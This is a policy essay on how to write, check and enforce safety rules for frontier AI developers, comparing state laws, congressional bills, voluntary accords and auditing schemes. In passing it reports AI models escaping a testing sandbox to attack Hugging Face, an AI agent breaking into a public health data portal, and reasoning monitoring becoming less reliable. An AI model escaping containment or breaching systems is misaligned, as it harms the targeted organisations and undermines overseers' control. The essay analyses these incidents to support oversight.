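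The public still can't tell how well companies are complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any were complying at all. The attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the summary will combine them and omit companies' names. Even an accurate summary could miss serious problems if developers weren't required to report them.

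### Promises to the White House

The US federal government tests AI models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported new agreements between the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow CAISI staff to evaluate models before and after release. An executive order in June 2026 then set up a pre-release review of models, which is also voluntary.

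After the summer's incidents, the White House sought broader promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists its four points: internal controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave, staff with enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems, outside assessments, and an independent board committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

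The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies, with xAI now represented by its owner SpaceX, agreed to some. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then.

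These promises are easier to check than the ones companies made to the White House in 2023, because outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. The companies will also write the minimum standards themselves. A company could therefore meet every deadline with a weak standard and an auditor who has barely started work. The accord also has no penalty for missing the deadlines.

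State law could make the promises partly enforceable. California's SB 53 bans large developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so the state might be able to sue a company that falsely announced it had put the promised controls in place. A company that wrote the accord's terms into its safety framework would also have a legal duty to follow them, at least until it changed the framework.

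### Could a government stop a release?

No American law requires a frontier developer to get safety approval before it releases a model, and none gives a regulator general authority to block a release. CAISI can test a model and warn the company about what it finds, but the company decides what to do. Officials may still have a good deal of influence, because the government is a large customer and a company that ignored a warning from CAISI would find it hard to defend itself if the model later caused a disaster. This influence is strongest when the president and the company both want to cooperate, so it is an unreliable safeguard.

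A developer can also decline to hand over a model. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it.

The release of Astra shows how much a developer can decide alone. OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released Astra anyway, treating the model's own good behaviour as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitoring. That decision may have been correct, but no American regulator had to agree to it, whereas airline passengers don't have to rely on Boeing's judgement alone.

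The European Commission has more power, but can generally use it only once a model is on the market. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Withdrawal would achieve little once people had downloaded the model's weights, and it would come too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing.

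China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if their services could influence public opinion. Much of the assessment concerns political and other prohibited content, so a service could pass without anyone checking whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

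### Stricter rules that governments have announced

California may soon go well beyond SB 53. After the summer's attacks, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend tougher rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out their proposals. Under these proposals, the state would write baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

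The legislature would have to pass most of these recommendations. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that one that takes effect sooner normally needs a two-thirds vote. A Justice Department task force is also challenging state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2026, Congress was considering several bills to create a federal regulator for frontier AI but had passed none.

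Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. The NRC similarly stations inspectors at nuclear plants. The EU teams would let officials see models during internal testing, when the AI Office currently depends largely on what companies tell it.

Australia's government announced mandatory obligations for AI developers after an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to the Australian magazine Information Age. The American state laws would not have made OpenAI tell Australia sooner, even with a wider definition of an incident, because they require developers to notify American authorities, not the foreign organisations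 that their models break into.

In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If those standards cover training and internal deployment, they could address risks that arise before a product goes on sale. Their effect will depend largely on whether they cover dangerous capabilities or mainly extend existing controls on content.

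## Who should write the safety standard for AI, and what should it require?

A lawmaker who wants to go further than California, New York and Illinois has to decide who writes the standard, what form it takes, which developers it covers and at what stage it applies. They also have to decide whether officials can stop a model, how the rules will change, and whether federal rules override state rules. Members of the US Congress have offered several competing answers since June 2026, but none had become law by early December.

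### The bills in Congress

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft's rules on frontier developers. Trahan has since revised that bill, and Obernolte has not formally backed the revision. In the first week of December, Senator Adam Schiff (D) introduced the MONITOR Act. In the same week, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) released a draft of the SAFE AI Act.

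*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three current proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on whether a developer must meet a federal safety standard, who tests its models and whether it needs approval before releasing them.

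| | FRONTIER Act, July version | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer must satisfy | Licensed auditors, who judge its own safety framework | No binding federal safety standard | The conditions for a licence | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
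| Power to stop a model | Temporary emergency orders | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce secretary can block release and issue emergency orders |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The July version already went beyond California's SB 53 in some ways. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that audit AI developers. The July bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. In SB 53, only one of the four kinds requires no harm.

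### Who should write the standard?

The three state laws mostly let each company write its own standard. That is quick, and the company knows its models better than anyone else does. Many people in the industry want to keep it that way. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes founders and investors at a San Francisco technology week as "ebullient" about the White House's hands-off approach. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more measured about a voluntary document that the White House and some leading developers released that autumn. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

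When companies write their own rules, the least careful company writes the weakest ones. Elon Musk has often warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Yet his company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare framework that describes its precautions only in general terms (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*), and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". They also asked for compulsory independent audits, and for evaluations before a company uses a model internally as well as before release. Their main evidence was the incidents of that summer and the accounts of several whistleblowers. The SAFE AI Act draft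 comes closest to meeting these requests.

If the government writes the standard, its officials may lack expertise or come under political pressure. The obvious author in the United States is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics have raised a similar concern about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new relationship with the White House. A president who controlled the standard could apply it leniently to a friendly company or use it to punish a hostile one. Fixed terms for the regulator's leaders and a duty to publish reasons for each decision would make that harder, but not impossible.

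A third option is for a recognised standards body to write the standard. Medical device makers routinely use standards from such bodies, and one international standard can serve many countries. But the bodies' committees work by consensus, which can take years, as the delay to the EU AI Act's standards shows. Companies that can spare the most engineers for this work also tend to have the most influence.

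### The industry's own authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a fourth arrangement, a joint body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that they hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted it to have federal oversight, but a draft executive order to that effect did not win enough support inside the administration. They have not said how the authority would enforce its standards.

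Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is in practice the only one it can join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm generally has to leave the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

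In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise so much government power without government supervision.

Without a law behind it, the AI authority could not stop a member that disliked a standard from resigning and continuing to sell models. It might also face antitrust challenges, because rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Congress could fix both problems by requiring frontier developers to join, requiring a regulator to approve the rules, and exempting approved rules from antitrust suits. The authority would then resemble FINRA in substance. As planned, it is closer to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations without a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to back it.

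Even a regulator with real legal power can be slow to act on warnings. Allen Stanford, a Texas financier, sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit with the help of a brokerage that FINRA supervised. In 2009 a committee appointed by FINRA's board found that the organisation had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. FINRA's staff had hesitated partly because they doubted that they had authority over certificates from an offshore bank.

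Critics of industry bodies also fear capture, meaning that the largest companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. These companies could demand tests so expensive that newcomers cannot compete, especially if the authority's three founders certify the auditors that everyone else must hire. But the record so far points more towards rules that are too weak. When Anthropic drafted a federal bill, critics complained that it let auditors certify themselves, and a rule that lax would not keep newcomers out. Requiring a public regulator to approve every standard, after hearing from smaller firms and outside researchers, guards against both overly expensive tests and weak rules.

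### What form should it take?

A goal such as protecting model weights from theft can be written into three different kinds of rule. A prescriptive standard might require two employees to approve every access to the weights. A performance standard might require that a team of professional hackers, given a month and $1 million, fail to copy them. California's rule is management-based, meaning the developer must describe how it protects the weights and then do what it has described.

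A prescriptive rule is easy to check but may be useless against new kinds of attack. A performance rule measures actual resistance to attack, but only if the hackers hired for the test are as skilled as real attackers. A management-based rule suits a young field, but a developer can satisfy it with a thin plan.

A law can start with the weakest form and give a regulator power to strengthen it. The June draft did this by letting the Commerce Department prescribe the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of the safety frameworks that developers publish. In the first year, the department might only collect the frameworks. If it then found that every serious developer limits access to its model weights in much the same way, it could make that the minimum for all. Once testers had learned how to measure security well, it could replace the minimum with a required result. Bullock considers this rulemaking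 power the biggest advantage of the June draft over state laws, although he doubts that Commerce's leaders were keen to use it.

Congress would have to grant the regulator's powers clearly. American meat regulators learned this after 1996, when they added a salmonella limit to the rules that required plants to write their own safety plans. When Supreme Beef, a Texas meat grinder, repeatedly failed salmonella tests, officials tried to close its plant by withdrawing their inspectors. A federal appeals court stopped them in 2001 because the statute let them act only on conditions inside the plant, and the bacteria could have arrived in meat the company bought. Bullock thinks today's courts are even less willing to read broad powers into vague wording.

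Opponents of early standards worry that lawmakers will lock in bad tests. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes private verifiers, says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likewise praises the July FRONTIER Act for leaving auditors to judge each framework and putting no detailed technical standards into law.

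They are right about statutes, because some of the measurements are still immature. OpenAI's June proposal for federal law, for example, would have CAISI measure recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress wrote today's best guess at such a test into law, developers might still be passing it long after it had stopped being meaningful. This is a reason to put the goal in the statute and the test in a regulation that officials can replace, but not a reason to leave developers without a binding standard in the meantime.

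### A general duty to prevent harm

Britain has a well-known AI Security Institute but no law on frontier AI safety. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the consequences in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The institute depends on developers' goodwill, so it has no guaranteed access to new models before release and cannot make a company act when they disagree about a risk.

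The committee lists ten gaps in British law. Parliament has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable, and officials have no legal right to examine models. The law does not require independent checks of developers' safety claims. Controls on training, containment and internal use are inadequate, and developers do not have to produce safety evidence before release or report incidents afterwards. The government cannot restrict or halt deployment. The remaining gaps are weak safeguards for irreversible releases, poor routes to compensation, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

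The committee proposes, among other remedies, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. It resembles the duty that British law has placed on employers since 1974, and the "duty of care" that Senate negotiators were considering in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a duty covers dangers that no regulator has thought of yet. It doesn't go out of date, and a company can't satisfy it by completing a list of tasks.

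The drawback is that a company may not learn what the duty required until a court rules. British workplace law reduces this uncertainty with approved codes of practice. A prosecuted employer that did not follow the relevant code has to show that it complied with the law in some other way. An AI duty could work similarly, with codes that officials revise as methods improve. The committee doubts that any single approach is enough. It also suggests targeted rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention.

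### Which developers should it cover?

Lawmakers need a way to pick out dangerous models without burdening everyone who trains one. They usually choose computing power because a developer can calculate it before training begins. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning, as California does.

The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. (This is an invented figure.) A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need

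10^26 ÷ 3³ = about 3.7 × 10^24

after three years. It would then fall below the EU's threshold as well as the American ones, while being exactly as dangerous as before. A fixed threshold would also catch more and more harmless models as computing gets cheaper.

A revenue threshold is easier to verify and exempts small firms. The June draft reserved its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A $2 million audit would cost such a company less than 0.4% of its revenue, but it would cost a start-up earning $10 million 20%.

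But a company can build a very powerful model before it earns anything. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, another LessWrong commentary, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Investors have valued it at $32 billion, although it had no revenue. The June draft would have exempted it from the audits and required a transparency report only when it released a model. Because the company plans to go straight to superintelligence, it might not release one for years. Lawmakers could close this gap by counting a developer's spending on computing as well as its revenue.

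A model's capabilities are the most relevant trigger for legal requirements, but this trigger is circular, since someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. It also rewards developers for testing badly or for releasing a model that underperforms in tests. A sensible law would use computing power or spending to decide who must run the tests, and the results to decide who faces heavier duties. A large model that turned out to be harmless would then need little more than a report.

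This also answers much of the objection that regulation would crush small firms and open models. Most of them build on models someone else trained and would fall below the first threshold. The hard case is a developer that wants to publish the weights of a model with alarming test results. Strict rules would burden that developer more than a rival that keeps its weights private, and they should, because published weights can't be recalled if the tests missed something.

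### At what stage should it apply?

Release is the easiest stage to regulate because it is public and the company chooses the date. But regulating only at release is too late to prevent theft or an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as requiring approval for release, whereas SAFE would have government evaluators test a model before the company uses it internally and again before release.

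Rules on training apply earlier in a model's development. SAFE would let CAISI require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which in Hashim's view would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. No earlier federal bill directly addressed the speed of AI progress.

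A regulator that controls training, though, has to judge a model that does not yet exist, using forecasts that developers themselves often get wrong. The case for such a power is therefore strongest in a narrow situation, if AI systems began designing their successors with little human involvement. A check at release could then come several generations after the decisions that mattered.

### Would a mandate help China?

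The most common objection to regulating at an early stage is that American companies would wait for permission while Chinese companies continued. How much the American companies would lose depends heavily on the stage at which they have to wait.

If a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and a regulator takes 30 days to review each one before release, customers get every model a month late. The delay never grows, because the developer can use the model internally and start on the next one during the review.

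Now suppose the review comes before internal use, and the developer needs each model to build its successor. The cycle lengthens from 90 days to 120, so over 720 days the developer completes six generations instead of eight. A competitor that started level and faced no review would be two generations ahead. Real developers could do some of the work during the review, so they would fall less far behind. But anyone who wants testing before internal use should accept that the race with China is a fair objection, and should either insist on short deadlines or let low-risk internal work continue during the review.

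The objection is weaker against the other duties. Writing a safety framework, reporting incidents and protecting weights better hardly slow research, and protecting the weights makes it harder for a foreign government to steal the results. Congress can also apply the same rules to Chinese companies that sell services to Americans, much as the FDA reviews imported pacemakers.

A domestic standard can't do much about model weights that people download from abroad. The British committee warns that Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control, and that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Only an agreement between governments could close the gap that domestic rules leave. In September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, and the committee wants Britain to use its G20 presidency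 in 2027 to secure a convention.

### Should officials be able to stop a model?

The US government has already restricted access to AI models without a statute written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 it used export-control law to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. Anthropic could comply in practice only by withdrawing the model from the public. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad release in July, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

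By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without a published framework, companies can't plan and the public can't judge whether officials are being too strict or too lenient.

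Congress is therefore deciding how to put into law a power that the executive already uses, and the bills differ mainly in who has to prove what. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting or pausing deployment in the most serious cases.

MONITOR puts the burden on the developer, as aviation and nuclear law do, because nothing can go on sale until the regulator approves it. The July FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government, by letting the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, says provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable.

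Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make stopping a model much harder. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that it applies only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

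Suppose tests leave a one in five chance that a new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Under a licensing law, the developer has to remove that doubt before selling the model. If the government instead had to meet the usual civil test and prove in court that the danger was more likely than not, it would lose and the model would stay on sale. A one in five chance of a danger this large is surely enough to justify a few weeks' delay.

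Anthropic had reason to want protection from officials, having just lost its main product to an order issued without a hearing. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this explains the draft, and that the company fears rules aimed at itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim also criticizes the draft, but thinks it handles security and models that escape containment better than FRONTIER does.

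In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for legislation. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

One procedure could address both fears. An official could stop a model at once for a short, fixed period, and then have to justify the order to a judge who hears both sides. The July FRONTIER Act's expiring orders are similar. This procedure suits emergencies better than routine doubts about a new model, for which a licence remains the stronger tool.

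### How should the rules change?

An AI law may become too weak as models improve, or it may turn out to require useless paperwork. The simplest solution is to let the regulator amend the details. Anthropic's draft would never have allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only another act of Congress could have strengthened it. This is the oddest feature of the draft, because Anthropic expects AI to progress very rapidly.

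Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. The delay would give officials time to hire evaluators and write proper standards, but a developer with a new model every 90 days would release six before the standards applied. It would be better to introduce duties that need no new standards, such as incident reporting, within weeks, and phase in the tests as officials finish them.

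Some lawmakers prefer an expiry date, which forces Congress to look at the subject again. But Congress may be too busy or divided to renew a law that works. In the autumn of 2025 it let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that share information about attacks, lapse for several weeks even though the law had support in both parties. An expiry date is safer on the parts of a law that restrict the powers of others, such as the June draft's ban on state laws about AI development, which would have ended after three years.

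### Should federal rules override state law?

Developers want a single national rulebook. One argument for it, made by Bullock, is that no state agency can match the federal government's capacity to run a complicated technical programme. OpenAI's June proposal would have copied the state laws into federal law and then overridden them. Trahan's announcement of the July FRONTIER Act, carried by Capitol Releases, promised a uniform standard that would prevent a "patchwork" of state rules.

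The patchwork of state laws is not very burdensome yet, because New York and Illinois borrowed so much from California. The more serious problem is that Congress might replace the state laws with something weaker. The coalition that wrote to the Senate asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and some conservatives object to any override on principle. Chip Roy, a Republican representative from Texas, called it a "non-starter".

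The June draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. No earlier federal statute uses that phrase, so nobody could be sure what it covered, and Bullock thought this alone made an otherwise good bill worse than nothing. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents that replaced only state rules on the same subjects. The July version moved in that direction by limiting the override to those three areas. Anthropic's draft was similar but would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

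All three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah to be able to add safeguards. Keeping state laws seems the better choice for now, because nobody yet knows whether the federal rules would work, and if they failed, state law would be the only binding protection left. The argument for a single set of federal rules will be stronger once a federal regulator has shown that it can regulate AI effectively.

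## How can compliance be checked and enforced?

A safety rule changes what a company does only if the company is likely to lose more by breaking it than by following it. That depends on how likely someone is to discover the breach and what happens to the company afterwards.

### Four possible checkers

| Checker | What it can see | Who pays | How it loses independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Everything | The company | Its managers want to release the product |
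| An auditor the company hires | Whatever the contract allows | The company | It fears losing the client |
| A licensed independent verification organisation | Whatever the law makes the company show it | Usually the company | Developers can choose the most lenient licence holder |
| Government staff with access to the models | Whatever the law lets them examine | Taxpayers, or a charge on the industry | Politicians lean on them, or they hope for a job in the industry |

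A company's own staff know best where to look for problems, but they answer to people who may not want to hear about them. Many of the Boeing employees who certified designs for the FAA reported undue pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes even a separate internal audit department as too dependent on the company to reassure outsiders.

Outside evaluators cannot reliably check compliance if they have little access. At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most could only send questions to a model and read its answers. They usually worked under confidential contracts, and some developers did not name them. An auditor may also be lenient with a client to keep its business, even if this year's fee is fixed. PIP chose and paid the notified body that failed to notice its fraud.

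If auditors need a licence, they can lose it for being lenient, even when their client welcomed the leniency. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body to inspect AI auditors and withdraw the credentials of bad ones. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

Government staff do not depend on developers for business, but governments struggle to hire them. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have let CAISI pay experts more than the normal federal scale. It would also have raised the centre's authorised funding from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

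People also move between government, industry and research. Since Ziosi and 12 co-authors studied SB 53, one of them has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field, but they make it hard to find fully independent checkers.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

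The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants had been required to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions. The scheme had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a state certificate, could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for cheating. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost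 about 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors were apparently not taking the measurements at all.

The researchers put a random half of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

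Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air from their boilers, but in the repeat measurements 59% did. Auditors reported readings just below the limit for 73% of plants, compared with 19% in the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5% of the total. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants improved most.

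Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. The difference therefore came mainly from incentives rather than the honesty or skill of particular auditors. A licensing scheme that selects good auditors could still produce bad audits if developers choose and pay them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements. The plants had good reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

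Central payment would be fairly easy to copy for AI. Developers could pay into a fund that a regulator uses to pay auditors it chooses. Random assignment is harder because it requires a pool of interchangeable auditors, like the more than 30 firms in Gujarat. Repeat checks would be hardest. Although two teams can measure the same chimney in the same way, they may get different results when they try to make an AI model misbehave because one team is more skilled.

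### How deep should an audit go?

Even an honest audit can mislead people if it examines the wrong thing. A developer's public chatbot may be well protected while a more powerful internal model is not, and a change to a filter can make earlier findings obsolete. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and to state how much confidence readers should have in their findings. They propose four AI assurance levels.

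| Level | Duration | Evidence and access | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; a few interviews | False statements by the company; anything outside the audited system | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals; unredacted safety cases; samples of training logs; interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
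| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; a right to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on the computer chips; surprise inspections by several separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

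At level 1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. They might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model being audited is the one customers use. Level 3 requires someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. At level 4, auditors borrow methods from the verification of arms treaties and assume that the company may be trying to cheat.

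Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Writing in January 2026, they expected the methods for level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. At any level, they want a finding to lapse when the model or its safeguards change significantly.

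The recommended minimum looks low after the summer of 2026. A level 1 audit of one of OpenAI's public products would probably not have covered the sandbox from which its models escaped to attack Hugging Face. A level 2 audit might have, if the auditors had chosen to examine it. Going further would cost several million dollars a year, which is little compared with the $300 million that the firm in the worked example ought to spend on safety, so price is not the main obstacle. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could sell or conduct such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But the paper openly acknowledges how little a cheap audit can establish.

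### What the state laws require

Only Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), they must do so every year from January 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read documents on site and may restrict note-taking.

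In its report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any important departures and assess the company's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials, too, are entitled only to a redacted copy under the audit clause.

The Illinois auditor would have much the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat before the experiment, since the client can hire someone else next year. The auditor's task under the law is also fairly easy, because a company passes if it has published the required documents and followed its own safety framework, even if the framework is weak. Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, licensed organisations would have had to judge whether each framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

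California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. A law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also decide how to suspend them for faults such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. These organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the law, calls the framework voluntary. A developer might still want an audit, because a court could consider it if someone later sued over harm from the model.

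Starting in January 2029, the other law bans unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state AI law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek a job with a client during the audit or punish employees who report wrongdoing. The state can remove an auditor from its register for breaking the rules.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature has told a commission to study how to license auditors, and could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". However, WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, says the audit requirement may make Illinois's law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than California's or New York's.

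### Who could do the audits?

Demand for auditors will grow before the supply does. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and Illinois will need auditors a year before California has to open its register.
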